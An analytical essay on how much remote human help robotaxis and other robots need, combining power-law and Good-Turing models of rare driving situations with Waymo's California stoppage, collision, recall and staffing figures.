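An opinion piece in The Robot Report urges 1X, which makes household robots, to make remote operation the product. Workers miles away would use the robots to clean homes and hotels or help in eldercare. This would be remote driving rather than remote assistance. The workers would stay even if the robots never met a novel situation, because customers would be buying human labour.

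### The price of stopping

All three predictions are easier to defend if a robot can stop safely whenever it meets a situation it can't interpret. A car then doesn't need to interpret every unusual scene, as long as it can recognize the ones it can't and wait somewhere harmless. Alex Harvey, then head of advanced technology at the British online grocer Ocado, told Reuters in 2022 that this strategy was viable for delivery vehicles at 30 mph, which can brake hard and request help, but not for vehicles on a motorway.

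If each of 3,000 cars on the road spent 1% of its time waiting for human guidance, about 30 would be waiting at any moment. That might be tolerable if they were spread across several cities and parked at the kerb, but not if they were blocking junctions together, as in the San Francisco blackout. According to Motional's letter, the company may send nearby staff to help in person when a remote assistant can't resolve a problem, which adds to the cost of a stop. People stuck behind a stopped robotaxi also lose time, which doesn't appear in any company's spending on remote assistants. Waymo's spending on help could therefore become negligible even if missing or slow help still caused significant disruption in a city.

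A company can also reduce stops and requests for help by avoiding difficult places. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that Waymo suspended freeway driving over problems in construction zones and recalled about 3,900 cars. Suspending service is a sensible response to a safety problem, but any resulting fall in requests would not mean the cars had learned to handle construction zones.

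Koosha Kaveh, chief executive of the remote-driving company Imperium Drive, told Reuters that edge cases would become less common as self-driving cars replaced less predictable human drivers. But he said they would never reach zero, and that vehicles would not be fully autonomous "even decades from now". His company has a commercial interest too, in a continuing need for remote operators. His argument also concerns a distant future in which robotaxis make up much of the traffic, and it does not apply to floods, fires or power cuts.

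Koopman warns that pressure to minimise requests can make cars less safe, because a car that fails to request help may do something dangerous instead. If a company rewards its engineers for a lower request rate, the rate might fall because the software can interpret more situations correctly or because it guesses more often. To tell which, regulators would need the request rate alongside crashes, traffic violations and blocked roads per mile, for the same cars driving in the same places.

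## How quickly a fleet runs out of new situations

Koopman's arithmetic for the heavy tail ceiling assumes that every kind of surprise on a list is equally rare, but some kinds are far more common than others. A fleet will meet a van parked across a lane in its first week, but may wait years to meet a loose horse. A model that includes these differences gives a less bleak outlook than Koopman's long list, and it explains how one side can be right about cost while the other is right about staff.

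### Common kinds first, rare kinds later

Suppose the most common kind of situation that a car's software can't handle occurs once every 1,000 miles, the second most common once every 4,000 miles, the third once every 9,000, the tenth once every 100,000, and so on without end. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each kind as soon as one car encounters it.

After 100 million miles, the fleet has probably met any given kind of situation that occurs more often than once in 100 million miles, which is the frequency of number 316. It will have missed a few of these and met some rarer kinds, for an expected total of about 560. After a billion miles, the cutoff is number 1,000 and the expected total is about 1,770, so ten times the driving has uncovered only 3.2 times as many kinds. First encounters have slowed from one every 360,000 miles to one every 1.1 million.

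In symbols, kind number i turns up with a probability per mile proportional to i^(−1/α), where α lies between 0 and 1. The example has α = 0.5. After n miles:

- the number of kinds the fleet has ever met grows as n^α
- the rate of first encounters per mile falls as n^(α−1)

A higher α means a heavier tail. The tenth most common kind of situation is 100,000 times rarer than the most common kind when α = 0.2, but only about 18 times rarer when α = 0.8.

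Samuel Karlin worked out the mathematics in 1967, and *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) gives a modern treatment. In this problem, someone throws balls at an endless row of boxes of unequal size and counts how many boxes contain a ball. Ecologists use the same mathematics for species, and literary scholars use it for the words an author knows.

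The list of situations in this model never ends, but the rate of first encounters approaches zero for every α below 1. So even if there is no limit to the kinds of situation a car can meet, as Koopman assumes, new ones can become arbitrarily rare after enough miles, and the number of miles needed depends on α.

### Ten times the miles and ten times the fleet

Suppose a company's cars have driven 100 million miles in total and now meet 100 new situations a week. Later, the company has ten times as many cars, and its total has reached a billion miles. In the last row of the table, the list of possible situations is finite rather than endless, and each kind turns up once in 100 million miles.

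| | Fall in new situations per mile | New situations per week | Growth in total miles needed to cut the rate tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 6.3-fold | 158 | 18 times |
| α = 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 316 | 100 times |
| α = 0.8 | 1.6-fold | 631 | 100,000 times |
| Finite list | about 8,100-fold | about 0.1 | 3.3 times |

With α = 0.5, if each new situation takes the same amount of human work, the cost of that work per mile falls by a factor of 3.2, as the optimists expect. But 3.2 times as many new situations arrive each week, so the people who expect the staff to stay are right too. Both sides could calculate correctly for the same company and still think they disagree, because one is looking at cost per mile and the other at headcount.

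The HEADCOUNT result depends on the fleet continuing to grow quickly. If the company stopped adding cars, the weekly number would fall, and with α = 0.5 it would halve by the time total mileage quadrupled. If the company instead added the same number of cars every month from the beginning, total mileage would grow roughly as the square of time, and the weekly number would stay level.

Cost depends more on α. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. To cut its rate of new situations tenfold, it would need a total of about 4.8 billion miles if α = 0.2, which would take a little over 20 years at that pace, or 27 billion if α = 0.5, which would take about 130 years. A fleet ten times larger would need only a tenth of the time.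 If α = 0.8, it would need 27 trillion miles, which no plausible fleet will drive. Anyone who expects help to become negligible through experience alone therefore assumes a fairly low α, unless help is already so cheap that its cost hardly needs to fall.

At present, how common the unmet kinds of situation are matters more than whether the list of them is finite. With Koopman's long list, a billion miles of driving removes only about 1% of the surprises. With the endless list at α = 0.5, going from 100 million miles to a billion removes two-thirds of the surprises that were left. Koopman's list does eventually run out, but only after several hundred billion miles.

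The assumption that engineers fix each kind of situation immediately is unrealistic but makes little difference. Suppose Waymo took three months over every fix. In June its cars would still have had trouble with every kind of situation they had first met since March, so their rate of trouble would have matched that of a fleet with immediate fixes at about 220 million miles. With α = 0.5, that rate is about 11% higher than if Waymo had fixed everything immediately. Fixes that never work would make a bigger difference than slow ones.

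### Two floors under the rate

Failed fixes and a changing world each put a floor under the rate. If r₀ is the rate at which cars met situations they couldn't handle when the fleet had driven n₀ miles, then after n miles the rate is roughly:

r₀ × [q + (1 − q) × (n/n₀)^(α−1)] + δ

Here q is the share of the original encounters that no fix ever eliminates, and δ is the rate at which cars meet kinds that did not exist before, such as a new sort of scooter or a new style of temporary road sign. The rate never drops below q times its starting level, plus δ. If q is 10%, experience can never cut the rate more than tenfold. Once the fleet is close to this minimum, trouble grows in proportion to mileage, which strongly supports HEADCOUNT. It supports COST only if the minimum is high enough to make the expense noticeable.

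The floor is hard to detect while the rate is still well above it. A fleet might start at 100 troublesome situations per million miles, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0. After ten times the miles, the rate is 32 per million if every fix works and 38 if q is 10%. Few companies could tell these rates apart in their own records, let alone in public ones. After 10,000 times the miles, the rates are 1 and 11. A company can therefore accurately report a steep fall in requests for years without learning whether the rate will end up near zero.

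Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones may be an example of q. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026, made corrective changes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Waymo cars had kept entering such zones despite the changes, and on 11 November it barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

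Six months of failed repairs don't show that a problem can't be fixed. The repairs may have worked on the layouts that confused the cars in May, and November's closure may have differed in some way that mattered to the software. In that case the cars had met a new kind of situation, and the ordinary tail explains the incident without any q. Only Waymo has the records that could show whether this happened.

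A constant rate per mile is a pessimistic assumption for δ. Suppose ten new kinds of situation appear in a city each month. A fleet of 100 cars and a fleet of 1,000 would each eventually meet nearly all of them and need to fix each one once. The larger fleet would meet them over ten times as many miles, so its δ would be about one tenth as large. The rate per mile stays constant only if growth also exposes the cars to more change, for example because the company keeps moving into new cities. Expanding into unfamiliar places also makes earlier driving less useful. When Waymo started taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, its cars began to meet a partly different set of situations from those on city streets.

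### Estimating novelty from a log

An operator doesn't need to know α to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet in its log. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of events. If a log of 10,000 events has 600 kinds that appear only once, the chance is about 6%. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

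This works because an event picked at random from the log can be treated as if it had happened last. It would then have been new only if no other event in the log was of the same kind, which is true of 600 events in 10,000.

The estimate is more reliable for moderate chances than for tiny ones. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error, over all underlying distributions, at between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n for a log of n events. With 10,000 events, this means a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points, which is tolerable for an estimate of 6% but too large for an estimate of 0.1%. An operator would need about 620,000 events to bring the worst-case error down to 0.1 points.

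The operator can also estimate α from the same log. Gnedin and colleagues show that, in the power-law model, the share of kinds that appear only once tends towards α as the log grows. If the 10,000 events fall into 1,200 kinds, and 600 of those appear only once, α is about 0.5. The operator could then forecast that by 100,000 events the chance that the next event is of a new kind will have fallen from 6% to about 1.9%, and check this once the log reaches that size.

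A raw log of help requests would need some preparation, because cars stop requesting help with a problem once engineers fix it, so repeats disappear. If every fix worked instantly, every remaining request would be the only one of its kind, and the estimate would be 100%. That figure would be accurate for requests but very misleading about how well the cars were doing, which would be extremely well. The operator should therefore also log encounters that the software now handles alone, or track new kinds per mile. For instance, if cars requested help once every 1,000 miles and 6% of requests were of a new kind, they would request help with a new kind of situation roughly every 17,000 miles.

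A demand surge causes the opposite problem. The estimate assumes that events are independent, but a power cut can produce thousands of requests about dark traffic lights in one evening. Adding 5,000 of these to the log of 10,000 would lower the estimate from 6% to 4%, although the cars would be no better prepared for anything else. Counting the whole power cut as a single event would be safer. Even a carefully prepared log would omit situations in which a car never asked for help.

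Operators are also tempted to check Good's estimate every week and announce success the first time it looks low, but the estimate was not designed for repeated checking. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure that remains valid however often the tester checks and whenever the tester decides to stop. On records of AI coding agents, its limits were tighter than those from a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking, and even tighter than a Good-Turing limit that allows for only one check.

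They also point out that no useful limit can be set before seeing the data, because for any amount of testing, some distribution has a tail heavy enough to keep the chance of a new situation close to 1. So no one can guarantee in advance that a billion test miles will be enough regardless of what the cars meet. Their basic method assumes that tasks come from a fixed distribution. They extend it to known differences between testing and deployment, but not to streets that change in unknown ways.

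### What counts as a new kind

All these numbers depend on how someone sorts events into kinds. Suppose an operator files everything involving cones under "construction". After a few months it will record no new kinds of construction event, and the estimate will be close to zero even if the cars keep driving into closures. If it files every arrangement of cones separately, almost every event will be new, and the estimate will stay close to 100% even if the cars handle all of them. A company could therefore make its estimate look better by using broad labels.

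Li and colleagues allow several definitions of an unseen failure, and the best is a failure that the existing fixes would not address. Under this definition, an operator could not call November's closure on US 101 familiar merely because the cars had seen construction before. It would have to show that the May repair, working as intended, covered that closure. Fixes that generalise also make the effective tail lighter, because if teaching a car why road workers hold signs solves a hundred situations, those hundred count as one kind. In these terms, much of the argument about whether broad training will help is about the value of α.

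However, engineers may need to see a situation more than once to fix it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea from states a machine-learning system has never encountered to states it has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. In the power-law model with α = 0.5, cars run into unfixed kinds of situations about 2.5 times as often when engineers need five examples of a kind to fix it as when they need one. As the miles add up, the rate still falls at the same speed, so needing more examples delays the optimists' forecast but doesn't refute it.

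Researchers define rare driving situations very differently. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* ranks scenarios by how common they are in nuScenes, a driving dataset, and counts all but the most common 80% as the long tail. Because 88% of scenarios take place by day, all night driving falls in the tail, along with overtaking and lane changes. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from Waymo, uses a much stricter definition. An automated search found that 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving it covered, met the criteria for the long tail, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of the selection, leaving 0.03%. Night driving is routine for licensed drivers, so the stricter definition is closer to what the dispute is about. But even a good estimate of the tail's size doesn't show how often each situation in it occurs, which determines how quickly new situations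 become less frequent as a fleet gains experience.

### What driving data show about the tail

No public estimate of α for robotaxis seems to exist, and the companies that could make one keep their request figures secret.

The closest thing to a measured exponent comes from data on how vehicles move. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) predicted each vehicle's acceleration from its recent motion and measured the prediction errors. Traffic simulators often assume that such errors follow a bell curve. On average, the bell curve underestimated the frequency of errors beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000, while a power law came within about 12% of the actual frequency.

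The exponent for Waymo's data was −0.230, where a more negative number means a heavier tail. Exponents for other automated-driving datasets ranged from −0.041 to −0.809, and those for human drivers speeding up and braking on German highways ranged from −0.211 to −0.573. So extreme manoeuvres are much more common than they would be under a bell curve, for both people and software.

Chen and colleagues measured the size of one quantity, not the number of different situations, so using −0.230 as α in the model would be a mistake. A car may brake very hard in a familiar situation, such as when a child runs after a ball, and may drive smoothly into a construction closure that its software has completely misinterpreted.

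Records of disengagements, when test drivers take over from the software, allow a rough check on whether problems become rarer with experience. If the model held and every disengagement involved a new kind of situation, a log-log plot of disengagements per mile against total miles would be a straight line with slope α − 1. Companies in California reported 5,328 disengagements over 1,116,605 miles between 2014 and 2017, or about one every 210 miles, according to *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues). *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) covers four companies over the following two years, when Waymo had about one disengagement every 12,000 miles and Zoox about one every 1,700.

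*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reanalysed those two years and found that the disengagement rate per mile had fallen at Cruise and Pony AI, stayed flat at Zoox, and shown no clear trend at Waymo. Waymo's 224 disengagements were so few and so unevenly spread that they are compatible with anything from a 47% fall per year to a 13% rise, so α could be almost anything. Disengagements are also a poor measure of the tail because they include repeats of old problems and depend on how nervous the test driver is, and the data are now seven years old.

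### How many miles it takes to verify a rare harm

Even if a company's cars almost never met anything new, the company would still have to show that the remaining surprises rarely hurt anyone. For the worst harms, this takes an enormous amount of driving. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark.

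The easiest case is a fleet that causes no deaths. If its true death rate equaled the benchmark, it would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Driving that far without a death therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is no worse than the benchmark. The miles needed are roughly three divided by the benchmark rate. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

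Stronger claims require far more driving. To estimate a death rate near the benchmark to within 20%, a company would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, over which it would observe about 96 deaths. If its cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that they were better. In 2016 these distances looked impractical. Google's whole fleet had driven 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion.

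By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, within a week's driving of the smallest of these figures. The larger distances were impossible to drive in 2016, but at its spring pace of about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would reach 5 billion in a little over 20 years and 8.8 billion in a little over 40. A fleet ten times as large could reach both within five years.

More common harms are already measurable. By Waymo's own figures, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. They were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.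 Differences this large can be detected in far fewer miles than the billions needed to detect a 20% improvement in the death rate.

It is difficult to use this record to settle whether people must stand by. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's technology may differ from what drove many of those miles.

Waymo also had remote assistants on call during those miles, so the crash figures describe the cars and assistants together and can't show how many serious crashes the assistants prevented, if any. To show with 95% confidence that cars without assistants were no deadlier than human drivers, a company would have to run them for at least 275 million miles without a death.

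## What the records of working fleets show

An outsider would want each company's rate of help requests over several years to judge whether robotaxis need less help than they used to. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for these rates and for the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did. In March, his office reported that all seven had refused to say how often their assistants intervene. California's regulators do collect a related figure for Waymo, the number of times a car stopped and got remote help. The number per mile was the same in the summer of 2026 as in the spring.

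### The companies' reasons

Most of the companies treated the figures as confidential. McNamara wrote that the figures would give Waymo's competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress and its plans for growth. Tesla skipped the question in its letter, going from 1(b) to 1(d), and mentioned trade secrets at the end. Interiano wrote that the frequency "varies" at Aurora and offered Markey's staff a private briefing. Zoox explained what happens when a car requests help but didn't say how often cars do.

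May Mobility, which runs self-driving vehicles for transit agencies, argued more convincingly that the numbers could mislead, because its rate keeps changing as the technology improves and companies have no standard way of measuring it. Nuro, which makes self-driving software, worried about security and privacy.

The lack of a standard makes it hard to compare companies, but a company could still show a trend by defining its own request rate and publishing it every year. The security argument is weaker, because it is hard to see what an attacker would do with a count of requests per mile. Trade secrecy is a more plausible reason, since a low request rate is one of the things these companies are competing to achieve. But Waymo says its rate is falling, and a company that keeps its rate secret can't expect outsiders to take its word for that.

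### Cruise's figures from 2023

The best-known rate of requests for human help is three years old and comes from Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. People probably got the belief that robotaxis get human help every few miles, which Brooks mentions without a source, from that report. Vogt replied online that the Times's figure counted how often cars opened a session with an assistant, and that the cars resolved many of these sessions before anyone looked. He said cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time.

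The two figures are consistent. A car averaging 10 mph in city traffic takes 15 to 30 minutes to cover 2.5 to 5 miles, and 2–4% of that time is roughly 20 to 70 seconds, a believable length for a session in which someone confirms a plan or draws a path. In an hour of driving, such a car would have two to four sessions but receive help for only a minute or two. A critic citing the number of sessions and Vogt citing the minutes could both be describing Cruise accurately.

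### What each measure counts

Companies and regulators have published several kinds of figure that sound alike.

| Measure | What counts as one event | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | A test driver takes over from the software | All driving with nobody at the wheel |
| Help request | A car opens a session with a remote assistant | Trouble that the car fails to notice |
| Stoppage | A car stops for at least a set time and can't go on without outside help | Help that arrives sooner, or while the car is moving |
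| Manual retrieval | Someone goes to the car and removes it | Every stop that a remote answer resolved |

Disengagements and stops with remote help measure different things. Waymo's test cars had about one disengagement every 12,000 miles in 2018 and 2019. In 2026, its driverless cars in California made a stop with remote help about every 200 miles. Comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that Waymo's cars became about 60 times worse during the years in which they stopped needing a driver.

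Disengagements are hard to interpret even within one company. Apple's test cars went from about one mile per disengagement to about 118 miles in one year, according to Claims Journal (2020), but Apple drove far fewer miles that year. The software may have improved greatly, or Apple may have dropped its hardest routes.

Staffing ratios don't show how often vehicles request help. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, and a company had to meet that ratio however rarely its cars requested help.

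California's definition of a stoppage came from a dispute over how much companies should disclose. In 2023, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, proposed that companies report every time a car entered a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the cars that someone had to retrieve in person. San Francisco's transport agencies thought a record of every call for remote assistance could be helpful.

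The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies to report fleet totals for stoppages of 30 seconds or more, and details of each one that lasts at least two minutes while the car is in passenger service. A request that a remote assistant answers in ten seconds does not appear in these reports. Since Waymo says the average exchange takes "a matter of seconds", the reports probably leave out most requests.

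The count may also include stops that needed no help. Waymo (2026) told the commission that, without reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received. Some cars may have been waiting in ordinary congestion. The count could therefore overstate or understate how often cars need people.

According to the same filing, Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the San Francisco blackout, but only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area that day. Reports that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled must therefore have counted some cars more than once, treating each stop as a separate car. Waymo had declined to give the number of stops three weeks before the filing, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

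### California's count for 2026

Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The figure comes from Waymo's filings with the commission and probably covers stops of at least 30 seconds, the threshold for fleet totals. In January, Waymo was still claiming that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports was confidential.

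Hubbard also gives the rate per mile for the previous quarter. Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the same filings, lists that quarter's miles and rides, so the remaining figures can be calculated.

| | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 28.1 million | 33.3 million |
| Rides | 4.22 million | 4.08 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Stops with remote help | about 138,000 | 161,824 |
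| Stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Stops per 100 rides | about 3.3 | 4.0 |

Stops per mile stayed level, so total stops rose with mileage, by about 17%. HEADCOUNT predicts this, at least for this part of the assistants' work. Stops per ride rose by about a fifth because the cars drove many more miles without passengers. This matters for COST because passengers pay for rides, not for the miles a car drives to reach them. A company could keep stops per mile steady and still see the cost of help rise as a share of its income.

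The power-law model gives a rough estimate of how much learning from experience might have reduced stops. If Waymo kept up its spring pace, its total mileage grew by about a fifth from the middle of one quarter to the middle of the next. With α = 0.5, new situations per mile should have fallen by about 9%. If stops had fallen by the same proportion, the rate would have dropped from 4.9 to about 4.5, which would show up in the published figures.

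That is weak evidence against the optimists. Many stops probably have familiar causes, such as a delivery van blocking a narrow street, and would not follow the model. Waymo could also have reduced the number of requests that its assistants answer within seconds, which this count would miss. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and Waymo was changing where it drove. Each quarter included part of the pause in freeway rides between May and late July.

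The last quarter of 2026 will be hard to compare with these two. After California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November, the company paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had allowed it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Freeway miles go by quickly and probably involve fewer stops, so without them the number of stops per mile could rise even if the software had not changed.

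Long stops also seem to be a small part of assistants' work. If each one took five minutes of an assistant's time, the stops in California would keep about six assistants busy around the clock. California accounted for more than half of Waymo's miles in the spring, so stops across the whole fleet might keep about 11 busy. Waymo had around 70 assistants on duty in February, when the fleet was smaller. The others must have been answering requests that never became long stops, doing other work such as checking cabins, or waiting.

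### More places and more incidents

In February 2026 Waymo had just over 3,000 cars in six cities, and by August it was deploying cars in 15, where they kept meeting situations they had "no script to handle", according to The Star. That same month CPUC (2026) ruled on Waymo's safety plan for a larger part of California and for a new vehicle, the Ojai. The territory in Waymo's California filings then grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18. Hubbard points out that this is the area Waymo reports on, and that the filings do not show where in it people took rides.

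Waymo was also driving more, so reports of more glitches don't show that its cars had more trouble per mile. California's collision counts, which include any contact, however minor, allow a proper comparison. The 2025 figures below come from Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, and the 2026 figures come from Hubbard.

| | Miles driven | Collisions | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
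| July–September 2025 | 17.0 million | about 165 | 9.7 |
| October–December 2025 | 24.7 million | 266 | 10.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.1 million | 291 | 10.3 |
| July–September 2026 | 33.3 million | 201 | 6.0 |

From summer to autumn 2025, collisions rose by about 60%, mostly because the cars drove more. The rate per mile rose by only about 11%. By spring 2026, collisions had risen again, but the rate per mile had fallen slightly. Both then fell sharply in the summer, even though the cars drove 18% more miles.

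Empty driving may explain some of the summer's improvement, because a car with no passenger has nobody to pick up or drop off. It can't explain all the improvement, since collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%. Over the same two quarters, stops with remote help per mile stayed level. The cars apparently got better at avoiding contact with other road users but still got stuck as often, so a falling crash rate is not good evidence that cars need less help.

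The number of cars in a recall is weak evidence of how common a fault is, because a software fault can put the whole fleet under recall after a handful of incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that on 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls that covered all 4,488 of its cars. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

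*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the recall notice for closed lanes lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have driven about 21 million miles in that time, or about 2.6 million for each known incident. The rate would be higher per freeway mile, and higher still per closed lane that a car approached, which is the rate that would show how well the software handles closures. A count of stops or requests for help would miss these incidents if the cars drove into the closed lanes without doing either.

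### Whether repairs hold

Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that software fixes have not always solved Waymo's problems. The freeway closures look like an example. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but Wilkins reports that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later.

Sataua, however, describes three Waymos entering a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, the day before the update. If Sataua and Wilkins describe the same event and Sataua's date is right, the event happened too early to show whether the update worked. If they describe different events, the update failed within days. The second reading is somewhat more likely because Wilkins relies on the recall notice.

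In the autumn of 2025 the Austin school district found that Waymos were driving past its school buses while children were getting on or off. By 20 November it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. It said that five of them came after Waymo told it about software updates meant to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined.

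In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars over the fault, although by its own account they had all received the corrected software by 17 November. To help with the training, the district let Waymo collect data on its buses with their lights flashing and stop arms out. More violations followed. By late January 2026 the district's total had passed 20, and the National Transportation Safety Board had opened an investigation. In at least one of the later cases, the car sent a request for help and the assistant gave the wrong answer.

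The repairs did not eliminate the violations, even though everyone knew what the cars had to learn and the district supplied examples. This supports Koopman's claim that retraining on a known problem can fail. It also fits the idea that some share of encounters, q in the power-law model, remains a problem after every fix.

It is less clear whether the repairs reduced the violations. The count seems to have grown more slowly after November, but the winter holidays took school buses off the road for part of that time. A list of violations alone can't show whether the repairs worked, because it doesn't include how many stopped buses the cars encountered. If the cars passed five out of 100 before the fix and one out of 100 afterwards, the repairs removed most of the danger, but they achieved nothing if the rate was five out of 100 throughout.

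Stopped school buses are also common on American streets, so the case is evidence of how reliably engineers can fix a known fault, but only weak evidence of how often cars meet situations nobody expected.

### Delivery robots and household robots

There is much less public data on other robots, and the choice of measure matters just as much. Suppose a company says its delivery robots drive themselves 99% of the time. On a 30-minute delivery, that leaves an average of 18 seconds of remote driving. A person might take over for 18 seconds on every trip, or for three minutes on one trip in ten. Both patterns fit the 99% figure, but the first requires a person ten times as often.

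A pavement robot moves at about walking pace and can usually stop without endangering anyone, so its maker can have it ask for help at the slightest doubt. A high request rate might simply reflect that choice. Hesitating causes more trouble for a robotaxi in moving traffic. Being able to stop safely weakens the safety half of DEPENDENCE, but it doesn't reduce COST if a person still has to answer each request. Stopping can also cause harm. A robot waiting on a dropped kerb can block someone in a wheelchair, and one that stops halfway across a road has the same problem as a robotaxi.

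A household robot can often stop safely too, unless it is holding something like a pan of hot oil. But its tasks vary far more than a robotaxi's, because customers will ask it for whatever they want done, while a robotaxi does one job in many places.

This can make a robot's request rate rise while the robot improves. A robot might do 1,000 familiar tasks a month and need help with 1% of them, or ten. New software halves that rate, so its owners replace 100 of the familiar tasks with new ones, and it needs help with a fifth of those. It now makes about 25 requests a month, although it has become better at the familiar tasks. Waymo's expansion into new areas could have the same effect on its rate of stops, so a rate for the same streets over time would be more informative than one for the whole fleet.

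Diamandis reported one error in 67 hours of continuous work by Figure's humanoid robots. A Waymo averaging 15 mph in California would make a stop with remote help about once every 14 hours, but these rates don't show which is more reliable, because an error is not a request for help and the work is completely different. The humanoids' one successful run also can't show whether their errors are becoming rarer.

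Figure's plan to count how often people step in during its home trials is more promising. The results would be most useful if the company kept some tasks the same from month to month and reported new tasks separately. It would also need to count help that the robot never requested. Owners of 1X's NEO, for example, can book a remote expert for a job that the robot can't do. A house that relied on such bookings every day could appear to need no help if the log included only the robot's own requests.

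## Staffing for ordinary days and for emergencies

The companies keep their request rates secret, but Waymo has disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. They supported 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. These figures allow a rough estimate of what help costs on an ordinary day, but not of how many people Waymo would need when hundreds of cars get stuck at the same time.

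### What an ordinary day costs

Waymo has 43 vehicles per assistant, but many of them are parked or charging. If the cars average 15 mph when driving, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 per assistant.

Each hour of an assistant's time covers about 340 miles of driving. At an assumed $30 an hour, including pay, taxes and overheads, help costs about 9 cents a mile. The table varies the hourly cost and compares the result with an assumed fare of $20.

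| Assumed cost of an assistant's hour | Cost per mile | Cost per ride | Share of a $20 fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3 cents | 29 cents | 1.5% |
| $30 | 9 cents | 88 cents | 4.4% |
| $60 | 18 cents | $1.76 | 8.8% |

The true average may well be below $30. Waymo runs assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and The Rundown AI reports that about half of the assistants are in the Philippines. Fares are harder to determine. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, found that his Waymo rides in San Francisco in early 2025 generally cost at least as much as an Uber.

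A taxi driver who cost the same $30 an hour and averaged 15 mph would cost $2 a mile, about 23 times as much as the remote help. Whether 4% of the fare is "negligible" depends on the company's profit margin. The estimate excludes the cost of the people who retrieve stuck cars. Paying a gig worker $20 to close a door costs as much as the remote help for 23 rides.

Waymo has 70 assistants on duty at a time, a figure that KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreported as the number of employees. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. Waymo probably needs at least 300 assistants to fill 70 seats.

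If all 70 assistants were helping cars every second, they would provide about 10.6 seconds of help per mile, or 4.4% of driving time at 15 mph. The real figure must be lower, because assistants also wait for requests and check cabins. Vogt's figure for Cruise in 2023 was 2–4%, so Waymo's staffing doesn't prove that its cars need much less attention than Cruise's did.

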